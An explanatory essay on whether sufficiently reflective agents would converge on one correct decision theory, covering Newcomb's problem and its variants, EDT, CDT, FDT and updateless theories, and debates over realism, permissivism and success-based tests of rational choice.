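# Whether sufficiently reflective agents would converge on one correct decision theory

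## The rival decision theories and what agreement between agents would mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and what it wants. Most decision theorists start from the rule that a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

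How probable an outcome is usually depends on what the agent does. An act can help cause an outcome or be evidence of it, and the rule leaves open which of these relations should count. The two usually go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying would make her more likely to pass and would also be good evidence that she will pass, so she reaches the same answer whether she reasons from causes or from evidence.

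In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle, invented by the physicist William Newcomb, in which the choice that is the best evidence of a good outcome differs from the choice that does the most to cause one. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes more than fifty years of debate about it "with no consensus in sight". The dispute has produced several rival theories of rational choice. Philosophers can ask which theory is right, and also whether agents who reflected long and well enough would all come to the same one or would reach different theories because they had started from different rules, beliefs or values.

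### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right in 99% of such cases has already guessed what the agent will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left that box empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what the box contains. The agent knows all this, cares only about money, and values each additional dollar equally.

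| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's doing it:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given that the agent does a. If the agent one-boxes, there is a 0.99 chance that the predictor foresaw it and the agent gets $1,000,000, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, there is a 0.01 chance that the predictor was wrong and the agent gets $1,001,000, and a 0.99 chance that the agent gets only $1,000, so the expected value is $10,010 +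 $990 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore one-boxes, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect, and chooses the act whose effects are best in expectation. Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. In the version that Lewis published in 1981, the agent first sorts the possibilities into states. Each state K is a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Then:

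EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K & a)

The probabilities of the states no longer vary with the act. In Newcomb's problem, the box is either full, with probability p, or empty. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The CDT agent doesn't need to estimate p, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

EDT and CDT differ little in their formal structure. As Schwarz explains, both can use the same equation for expected utility and require its states to be independent of the acts, but they disagree about whether "independent" means probabilistically or causally independent. James Joyce made a similar point with a representation theorem in 1999. Such theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey certain constraints, such as transitivity, chooses as if maximising expected utility. According to the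 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce's theorem yields either EDT or CDT depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Two agents could therefore accept every constraint the theorem needs and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The same conflict arises without the predictor. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a case from Lewis in which an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way.

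The payoffs exactly match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. A CDT agent defects because she cannot influence her twin and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating would be excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too, so two EDT agents leave with $1 million each.

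EDT and CDT can disagree even when the twins are imperfect. Schwarz uses an example with two ordinary suspects. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one year; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is 2.4 years given that she stays silent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8) and 4 years given that she confesses (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0), so EDT favours silence. CDT favours confessing, because confessing saves her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner stays silent.

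Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose functional decision theory (FDT), which also recommends cooperation. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the twins compute the same function, imagining that it returns "defect" means imagining that both twins defect. The FDT agent therefore cooperates. She also one-boxes, because an accurate predictor has a model of the function she computes. Unlike the EDT agent, she ignores merely statistical correlations.

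FDT requires an agent to reason about what would follow if a function returned a value that, mathematically, it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has shown how to work out such dependencies from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. William MacAskill (2019) is harsher in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calling FDT less a new theory than "a promissory note". This matters for convergence because two agents could both endorse FDT and still disagree about what to do if they disagreed about which things depend on the function.

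### Transparent Newcomb

EDT and FDT give the same answers so far, but they disagree about a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. The agent sees the million.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent does the same. She already knows what the second box holds, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The predictor can foresee this, so agents of either kind will almost always find the second box empty.

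Updateless theories avoid that result by changing both what the agent chooses and the probabilities by which she chooses it. She picks a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and she picks it by her prior, the probabilities she held before she looked:

choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(o | π) × U(o), with P the prior

By the prior, the policy "take one box if the million is there, both if it is not" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy "take both whatever I see" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The updateless agent adopts the one-boxing policy and sticks to it even when she can see that both boxes are full. She does what she would have committed to beforehand if given the chance. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, works this way, and so does FDT on most readings.

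*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two questions that earlier presentations of FDT had treated as one. The first is whether the agent connects her choice with the world by evidence, by physical causation, or by the kind of logical dependence that links the calculators. The second is whether she takes her observations into account before choosing. Combining the three answers to the first question with the two answers to the second gives six theories.

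| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The surprising row is the one for updateless CDT, whose agent one-boxes but defects against her twin. She one-boxes because her policy, unlike her act, causally influences the prediction. She defects because her policy has no causal influence on her twin's. Going updateless is enough to get the million from a predictor, but cooperation between causally isolated twins also requires evidential or logical reasoning.

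MacDermott and colleagues also explain why the predictor in the transparent case has to predict a policy. If she simply predicted the act, an agent who took one box only when the million was missing would prove her wrong every time, contradicting the assumption that she is reliable. Predicting what the agent would do on seeing a full box removes the contradiction.

Many philosophers find the updateless answer hard to accept. MacAskill proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. Someone who sees $1,001,000 and takes $1,000,000 violates it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people inclined to take both boxes rarely see a full box. That reply supports being the sort of agent who one-boxes, but the two sides dispute whether it also supports taking only one box once the million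 is in sight.

The list of candidates is also still open. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that another theory, PDT, is optimal among all decision theories, and that CDT is better than EDT. The proof assumes that agents' models are correct where their choices rely on them, and that the theory an agent follows affects her utility only through the act it leads to.

### What would count as agreement

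If two agents both one-box in Newcomb's problem, their agreement may mean very little. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT assign an act the same value whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it, and most everyday decisions are roughly like that. Shared verdicts are informative only in the unusual cases where the theories diverge, and even there two agents can agree for different reasons, as CDT and EDT agents do in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

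Agents who share a theory can also reach opposite verdicts. An EDT agent who believes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem just tosses a coin values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so she takes both boxes, while an EDT agent who trusts the predictor takes only one. Any fair test of convergence therefore has to give the agents the same beliefs about the problem.

A deeper ambiguity is whether a decision theory is a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure. In ethics and decision theory, a criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes a choice right or rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A decision procedure is the rule or algorithm an agent actually uses to choose. MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate is the standard for winning, as a criterion of rightness is the standard for choices, but a player who thought only about checkmate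 would lose a lot of games and would do better to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

Agents can agree on a decision procedure while disagreeing about the criterion of rational choice, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a causal decision theorist may grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when, by its own standard, agents should not use it as their decision procedure, and CDT is self-effacing in cases like this one. A causal and an evidential decision theorist could thus train themselves into the same habit and still disagree about whether it leads them to act rationally. Conversely, two people who both accept CDT as their criterion will have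 reason to cultivate different habits if only one of them expects to meet predictors.

So convergence may mean that agents reach the same verdicts, use the same procedure or accept the same criterion, and evidence for one kind of convergence is not automatically evidence for another. How much the difference matters is disputed. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether FDT is meant to assess acts, agents or procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. If they are right, a criterion that recommends using some other procedure loses much of its claim to be correct. But if the criterion and the procedure should be kept separate, as MacAskill thinks, the question Nozick raised might still be open even if every agent came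 to one-box.

### What counts as reflective

"Sufficiently reflective" is as unclear as "agree". It might describe an agent who has heard and properly weighed every argument for and against each theory. Philosophers practise this kind of reflection, and it bears most directly on the criterion. Specialists who know one another's arguments well have so far remained split, which is not encouraging for convergence.

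"Reflective" might instead describe an agent who knows all her beliefs and desires and how she turns them into choices. This self-knowledge adds no new argument, but it changes the probabilities that go into the formulas, sometimes with odd results. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an EDT agent who is certain in advance that she will one-box. She gives two-boxing probability zero, so she has no conditional probability with which to evaluate it, and she one-boxes. Had she begun certain that she would two-box, she would have two-boxed, so two EDT agents with complete self-knowledge can make opposite choices.

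"Reflective" might also describe an agent who can rewrite her own decision rule. A CDT agent who learned of Newcomb's problem before the prediction would turn herself into a one-boxer, since changing at that point would cause the predictor to fill the box. Which rule she would adopt overall, her successor rule, is a separate question. The ability to rewrite oneself does not depend on wisdom. A short computer program can overwrite its own code without considering any arguments, while a philosopher who has spent a career on Newcomb's problem may be unable to change how she chooses.

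The hope for convergence draws on a comparison with arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares write that someone who found two calculators performing the same calculation on different sides of the universe might suppose that humans and aliens had each discovered the axioms of arithmetic. In the same way, they suggest, two species might independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. On this view, an agent who starts with a poor theory can see its failings and move to a better one, and agents who keep doing so will arrive at the same theory. The opposing view is that an agent can judge her theory only by standards she already has. A CDT agent revises her rule by asking what the revision would cause, an EDT agent by asking what it would indicate, and an updateless agent by consulting a prior that other updateless agents may not share. Reflection would then make each agent follow her original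 standards more closely, and agents whose standards differed enough at the start could go on disagreeing however long they thought.

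## Whether there is one correct decision theory to find

The comparison with arithmetic assumes there is a correct decision theory to discover. Two species could each find out that 7 is prime because it is prime whether or not anyone has noticed. Philosophers disagree about whether a decision theory can be correct in the same way, and their disagreement involves four claims that are easy to confuse.

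Realism about decision theory is the view that there is a fact about which criterion of rightness is correct. Uniqueness is the view that rationality allows exactly one response to a given situation, while permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows several. A realist can be a permissivist, since it might be a fact that rationality sometimes allows several responses. The claim that reflective agents will converge is a prediction about what they will come to think or do.

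Realism doesn't imply convergence. If EDT is the correct criterion, a population of CDT agents who judge every argument by CDT's standards might reflect forever and stay wrong. Ben Garfinkel accepts this point in the LessWrong post *Realism and Rationality* (2019). Garfinkel points out that not everyone is convinced the universe is billions of years old, even though it is, and that most realists would agree that no argument for a normative claim could persuade every possible mind. Garfinkel also takes seriously the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that natural selection shaped our intuitions about what we should do without selecting them for accuracy, so it would be surprising if they tracked normative facts. Such facts could in principle exist without anyone being able to detect them, though Garfinkel expects most people to find that absurd.

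Convergence does not imply realism either. Suppose one-boxing felt natural to every surviving agent because their ancestors had prospered by being predictable and keeping their promises. That shared history would explain their agreement whether or not Newcomb's problem has a correct answer.

Some philosophers define the correct decision theory as the one people would hold at the end of ideal reflection, so that agreement there would make a theory correct. If agents ended up with different theories, either each would have her own correct theory or there would be none. Joe Carlsmith, discussing ethics, worries that this kind of inquiry would be "map-making with no territory", since an inquiry normally has a subject that exists before anyone inquires.

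### What calling a theory "correct" assumes

Garfinkel's main argument is that if anti-realists about normativity are right, no decision theory is correct. A decision theory, as philosophers usually understand it, is a claim about which act an agent should take, and anti-realists hold that there are no facts about what anyone should do. Garfinkel compares many people on LessWrong, where much of the work on updateless theories began, to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one. They seemed to Garfinkel to be anti-realists, yet they also argued that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that FDT is better.

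The argument depends on there being no ordinary fact for the rival theorists to disagree about, and Garfinkel defends this using Newcomb's problem. Everyone agrees that an agent who one-boxes will most likely get a million dollars. Everyone also agrees that she would get more if she two-boxed while the contents of the boxes stayed the same, but not if she had been born a two-boxer with everything else at her birth the same. "So I don't understand what the open question could be," Garfinkel writes, unless the two sides disagree about something beyond these facts, namely what the agent should do.

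An anti-realist might try to define "should" in ordinary terms. Garfinkel draws on an objection by the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why this is difficult. In Garfinkel's example, a man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The lollipop makes the expected value slightly positive. One decision theorist says he should accept, and another, who thinks it rational to avoid risk, says he shouldn't. If "he should accept" just means "accepting maximises expected value", the first theorist's claim is a tautology and the second's is obviously false, yet they seem to be having a real argument. Defining "should" as "what a winning agent would do" is no better, because a man who accepts might win but will almost certainly lose.

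Garfinkel is not a committed realist and calls realism metaphysically and epistemically suspicious. The argument is about what opponents of realism have to give up, and they have replied in several ways.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, objected that few people on the forum reject all normative facts, and that more of them are realists about rationality who doubt only that there are moral facts. Another commenter cited a 2016 survey of the forum's wider community. Of the respondents who picked a view of moral statements, 5.1% thought they are all false and 9.5% thought they are neither true nor false. Garfinkel conceded that the argument might apply to fewer people than the post had suggested. This doesn't weaken the argument, because realists about rationality already accept its conclusion.

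The commenter ESRogs questioned whether there must be either one precise fact about what we should do or no fact at all. A compass points north, but in Greenland the magnetic pole and the Earth's axis lie in different directions, and in space there is no north. People can still give directions, and "should" might work the same way. It might refer to several things that usually go together, so we can sensibly call choices better or worse even though no single rule fits everything we mean by the word. This fits decision theory rather well. Studying for an exam both causes a good outcome and is evidence of one, but in Newcomb's problem one choice causes a better outcome and the other is evidence of one. If ESRogs is right, no further fact settles which of the two a reflective agent should follow, even after she has seen them separate.

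Richard Ngo proposed reading such claims as conditional on a goal. "If you want to understand the world, reason in this way" can be an empirical claim about which methods work, which is true or false without any normative facts. Garfinkel answered that people can agree about how the methods perform and still argue intelligibly about which to use. For example, someone might accept a proof that a method of updating beliefs succeeds given unlimited experience, but reply that people with short lives should use a more cautious one. Ngo thought this disagreement would be about a hidden empirical assumption, that what works in the limit also works well enough in practice. He may be right about methods of forming beliefs, but his reply is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, because the description of the case leaves no empirical assumption to uncover.

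Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, accepted more of the argument than the others did and thought the loss bearable. In his view, decision theorists could keep working out which ideas of causation and evidence matter to them, as people who like to systematise their intuitions, but they would give up the claim that an alien who rejected the result was making a mistake.

Garfinkel's argument concerns only the criterion of rightness. Once we choose how to measure performance, which algorithm performs best in a given set of problems is a factual question, so anti-realists can without contradiction expect agents to converge on a decision procedure.

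### Programming languages and chemistry

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a post that Garfinkel cites, argues for the anti-realist side by comparing arguments about the best decision theory to arguments about the best programming language, unlike arguments about the chemical structure of benzene. The structure of benzene is a fact that some chemists got wrong, whereas programmers may prefer different languages because they have different jobs to do.

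The post starts from the natural idea that one theory is better than another if its choices lead to better outcomes. This is clear enough in everyday life but not in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's reliability means that the agent was never going to choose otherwise. Comparing her options therefore means imagining that something about her had been different. This could be a miracle at the moment of choice, a different program from the start, or a programmer with different habits. The post lists eight such readings of "better", which favour different theories, and argues that once someone has picked a reading, there is nothing left to argue about. For example, if choices are small miracles that leave the boxes as they are, CDT is best by definition.

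The post invents Floating Decision Theory to show that intuitions about choice can mislead. The theory is like CDT, except that it tells a person falling from the Empire State Building to float gently down. Floating would be better than falling, but a theory can't make it possible by describing it as an option. A commenter replied that a decision theory only has to handle the options an agent really has. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether one-boxing is a real option for someone the predictor has correctly identified as a two-boxer.

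The post claims to offer a strong initial case against realism, but not a proof. Its best critic, a commenter named Jessica, suggested that decision theory is more like chemistry before its modern concepts. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had their own ways of thinking about materials, and they might have thought none was best. The concepts of elements and molecules later proved far better than any of them. Decision theory has already gained probability theory, utility theory and the Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own). Given that progress, and how confused people still are, Jessica expected more discoveries of the same sort.

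Another commenter thought the comparison worked only if the aim of decision theory is to build useful agents, as chemists build useful materials. But people in the debate often seem to be looking for truths about rationality. They argue, for instance, that we should cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse because EDT is right.

The objection is good, and the history of chemistry strengthens it. Chemists could test their schemes against results they all accepted, such as whether a metal dissolved or how much a gas weighed, but the two sides in Newcomb's problem already agree about every result, so they have no such test. Better concepts could still show that one side had misunderstood the question, and on that point Jessica's optimism may be justified. But the comparison with chemistry gives more reason to expect agreement about which concepts and procedures are useful than about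 which criterion is correct. Even the programming-language comparison is compatible with agreement about usefulness, since programmers with the same job, the same machines and enough experience may well settle on one language.

Ngo had earlier named a belief much like Jessica's "realism about rationality". Ngo describes it as the belief that a set of simple ideas elegantly describes the agents who do well at their goals, not a belief about what anyone should do. On this view, rationality is like momentum, which physicists define with an equation, and unlike evolutionary fitness, which depends on everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo was sceptical at first but later came to accept something very close to this view. A person could accept it and still be an anti-realist in Garfinkel's sense.

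### Whether rationality could permit more than one theory

Even if there are facts about rational choice, they might permit more than one decision theory. Philosophers have debated this mostly in connection with belief. In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), Roger White imagines a juror whose evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. It seems that she could then do as well by taking a pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random as by weighing the evidence. White finds this absurd and concludes that the evidence does not permit both beliefs.

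Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people can rationally weigh evidence by different standards. A juror who trusts her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a pill that gave her a belief at random, even if she grants that another juror could rationally use different standards. Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum, in their survey *The Uniqueness Thesis* (2016), distinguish several versions of uniqueness and explain why permissivists find the arguments for it unconvincing.

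White's argument can be adapted to choice rules. If rationality permits both CDT and EDT, an agent facing Newcomb's problem could apparently do as well by letting a coin choose her theory. Schoenfield's answer can be adapted too. A committed CDT agent values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, so by her own standards letting the coin decide would cost her $500 on average, and she has a reason to stick with CDT. An EDT agent can reason similarly.

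This defence of permissivism counts against convergence because it gives each agent a reason to keep her current theory. New evidence, such as a confession, might lead jurors with different standards to agree. But the agents in Newcomb's problem already know everything relevant about the case, so if rationality permits both theories, more information will not resolve their disagreement.

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers a detailed example of permitted variation in how agents choose. Buchak lets agents differ in how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble that yields utility b with probability p and a lower utility w otherwise:

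value = w + r(p) × (b − w)

The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². She values a gamble that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails at 0.25 × $100 = $25, so she would rather have a certain $40, even though she values each additional dollar equally. Buchak argues that neither this agent nor one with a different r who takes the gamble is irrational.

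How far this supports permissivism about decision theories depends on whether r counts as part of the rule. If it does, rational agents follow many rules. If each agent instead supplies r, as she supplies her desires, they all follow Buchak's rule, differing only in their inputs. Someone who believes in one correct theory could accept the second description and still expect reflective agents to make different choices.

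Even if agents may rationally differ about risk, it would take a separate argument to show that they may also choose between CDT and EDT. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats how to score a gamble and what to suppose when considering an act as separate questions, though it adds that the answers constrain each other. In Newcomb's problem, agents with the same attitude to risk can still choose differently. With r(p) = p², a cautious EDT agent values one-boxing at 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100 and two-boxing at $1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000 = $1,100, so she one-boxes. A cautious CDT agent still values two-boxing at exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever she thinks is in the box.

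### How agents could recognise the correct theory

Many philosophers look for the right decision theory by reflective equilibrium, adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. People start with different judgements, so they could use this method carefully and still reach different theories. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that the method gives too much authority to judgements about cases. On this view, to judge that one should cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma is to judge that there are decisive reasons to cooperate, so the judgement can help people find those reasons but adds no further support for cooperating.

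The reason might be that the twin is logically guaranteed to choose as the agent does. The agent should then ask whether that guarantee is a good reason in itself, even though it gives her no physical influence over the twin. Or the reason might be that she *is* her decision algorithm, and so is in both rooms. In that case, DiGiovanni says, she needs grounds for thinking that she is an algorithm and not simply a human being, other than that this view gives the verdict she wanted.

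This method would remove some disagreements, since people who chose a theory only because it fit their favourite verdicts would have to start again. It might not remove all of them, because DiGiovanni allows that some reasons may be compelling without further support, and two agents could find different reasons compelling. One commenter worried that reflective equilibrium seems to imply anti-realism about decision theory, given that people's intuitions differ, and called anti-realism "plausible but not likely". The same worry applies to DiGiovanni's method if people's intuitions about reasons differ as much as their intuitions about cases.

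### Wei Dai's six possibilities

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out six ways that facts about values and facts about rationality might combine. Dai finds all six plausible and does not choose between them.

| | What there are facts about | What happens to agents' values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What everyone should value, and which decision theory and prior to use | Most intelligent beings discover the facts and come to share similar preferences |
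| 2 | What everyone should value | Most beings share moral values but keep values of their own as well |
| 3 | How to turn drives, emotions and vague intuitions into preferences | There is a right way to form preferences, but no set that everyone should have |
| 4 | Rationality, but none of the above | Each person's reflection settles on one set of values, which depends on her psychology |
| 5 | Rationality, but none of the above | Reflection can lead even one person to different values, depending on whether she had coffee first |
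| 6 | Nothing normative, including what is rational | There is no fact about which values or which decision theory to have |

The fourth and fifth possibilities matter most here because they combine facts about rationality with lasting disagreement about values. Agents could all discover the correct decision theory and still want different things. Only the first possibility implies that most intelligent beings will find the facts about decision theory, because it also assumes that species able to build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them. A commenter noted that evolution could also give such species similar preferences without any normative facts.

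Wei Dai illustrates the sixth possibility with a world in which no decision theory outperforms all others in every situation, and there is no obvious or widely accepted way to say which one wins overall. The first condition probably holds in our world. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes how to construct a problem case for any decision theory, which could be taken to show that every theory can be outperformed. A commenter on Wei Dai's post gave a blunt version, in which a powerful being instantly destroys any agent that uses the theory in question.

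Such cases don't show that no theory is correct. A realist can say that people may do badly by following a correct criterion when someone punishes them for following it, and two-boxers already say something similar about Newcomb's problem. The second half of Wei Dai's description supports anti-realism more strongly, but only for someone who thinks that a theory's correctness depends only on how well its followers do.

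## Whether "the theory that does best" picks out a winner

Agents who reflect on their decision theory need some standard for ranking the alternatives, and the obvious one is results. People make decisions in order to get what they want, so the better theory would seem to be the one whose followers get more of it. Most one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem rich and most two-boxers do not, so a one-boxer can ask a two-boxer, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the argument behind the taunt is:

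1. Agents who one-box end up with $990,000 on average.
2. Agents who two-box end up with $11,000 on average.
3. Anyone facing the problem can know this before she chooses.
4. It is irrational to choose an option when another foreseeably does better on average.
5. Therefore it is irrational to two-box.

The first three steps follow from the description of the case, so the dispute is about the fourth. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, imagines a dinner at which known followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while known followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests predictably eat better, but nobody would count that in favour of CDT. Causalists say the same about Newcomb's problem, since every one-boxer who left with a million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while every two-boxer who left with $1,000 chose between $1,000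 and nothing.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow credits this reply to Lewis (1981) and Joyce (1999) and develops it into a rival measure of success. On average, a two-boxer has $11,000 in front of her and takes all of it, while a one-boxer has $991,000 in front of her and leaves $1,000 behind. Gallow's causalist concludes that we should judge choosers by the wealth their choices create, as we judge an heir's investments by what they add to the inheritance. She accepts that a rational chooser may then end up poorer than an irrational one. Her evidentialist friend disagrees, because leaving the thousand behind is excellent evidence that the million is there, and she thinks this entitles her to credit for the million.

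Causalists cannot simply use the same taunt against EDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis explains that no predictor could announce a reward for whatever EDT counts as irrational, because the announcement would make that choice good news and EDT would then recommend it. Causalists have had to use other cases, such as a betting case by Frank Arntzenius in which followers of CDT predictably outearn followers of EDT.

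Our sense of who is doing well also depends on how someone tells the story. In *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a visitor meets two professors. One of them, Professor Causey, keeps touching special electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet has already predicted whether a passer-by will touch it. If it predicted a touch, touching it brings a shock and walking past brings a worse one. If it predicted no touch, it gives no shocks and plays a pleasant melody when touched. Touching is better either way, although people who walk past almost never get shocked.

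Professor Evidentia prepares to shock the visitor because she wants the visitor to suffer as few shocks as possible. Last week, a device gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would not shock her today, and none if it predicted that she would. The visitor, who remembers no shocks, begs Evidentia to stop. Both professors look absurd, but their choices have the same structure, and almost no decision theorist holds a view that makes both irrational. Elga conjectures that the details of at least one case mislead our intuitions.

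### Eight readings of "better"

People who put such intuitions aside still have to decide which agents to compare. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives eight readings of "better", which involve different comparisons.

| | A theory is better than its rival if… |
|---|---|
| 1 | an agent would do better if a miracle at the moment of choice made her choose as it recommends |
| 2 | actual agents who more often choose as it recommends do better |
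| 3 | actual agents who adopt or apply it do better |
| 4 | an agent would do better if a miracle, at the time her makeup was fixed, made her choices agree with it |
| 5 | an agent would do better if a miracle at that earlier time made her apply it |
| 6 | agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt it, once they consider it, do better |
| 7 | programmers who build agents to reason towards the choices it recommends produce agents that do better |
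| 8 | programmers who themselves accept it produce agents that do better |

On the first reading, CDT wins in Newcomb's problem, since the miracle comes too late to change what is in the boxes. On the second reading, EDT wins, because actual one-boxers collect far more than actual two-boxers. The post calls the second reading "essentially the definition of EDT", but the two can differ. In the transparent version, actual one-boxers do better than EDT agents, who take both boxes. EDT fits the second reading only if we compare agents who have the same information when they choose.

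The timing of the miracle also matters. On the fourth reading, it happens before the prediction, so the predictor can take it into account, and one-boxing wins. The second and third readings give different results if a demon punishes agents who reason by EDT but spares those who one-box out of habit. Someone designing an agent has reason to care about the seventh reading, while someone already standing in front of the boxes may care more about the first, so they could rank the theories differently even if they agreed about every payoff.

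### Fair problems

Any theory does badly in a world where someone punishes its followers, so Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim for FDT to "fair" problems. As MacAskill quotes them in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a problem is fair if the agent has no false beliefs and what she gets "depends only on the agent's behavior" in that problem.

Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and later published his main criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. One concerns the word "depends". If it refers to evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it refers to the kind of dependence causalists care about, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored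 to FDT. MacAskill makes a similar charge. He argues that CDT, EDT and FDT are rival accounts of what expected utility is, so declaring FDT the winner in the classic cases assumes the account those cases were supposed to support.

The same difficulty arises in deciding which agents face the same choice. For Schwarz, two agents do so only if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including the contents of the boxes. By that standard, two-boxers always earn $1,000 more. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, requires only that the agents have the same information, which puts one-boxers ahead in the original problem but not in the transparent one. Defenders of FDT group agents who see a full box with agents who see an empty one, which puts their theory ahead in both. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own method, thinks nobody has one for the others, and concludes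 that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments "always beg the question".

### Success-first theories

We can make the test more precise by specifying what we vary. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theorists to pharmacists, who vary the treatment and measure its effect on the disease. In Newcomb's problem we can vary either the agent's act or her decision theory. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing wins by $1,000. If we vary the theory, the predictions vary with it, and theories that recommend one-boxing win by a wide margin in both the original and transparent versions. Greene calls theories that do well by the second test "success-first". On this view, causalists and their opponents can agree about what causes what and disagree only about what to test.

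Greene's test differs from EDT. In the standard Smoking Lesion case, a condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless and Susan would enjoy it. On a simple application of EDT, she should abstain because smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. Greene's test favours smoking because neither Susan's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition. Abstaining would deprive her of some pleasure without preventing any cancer.

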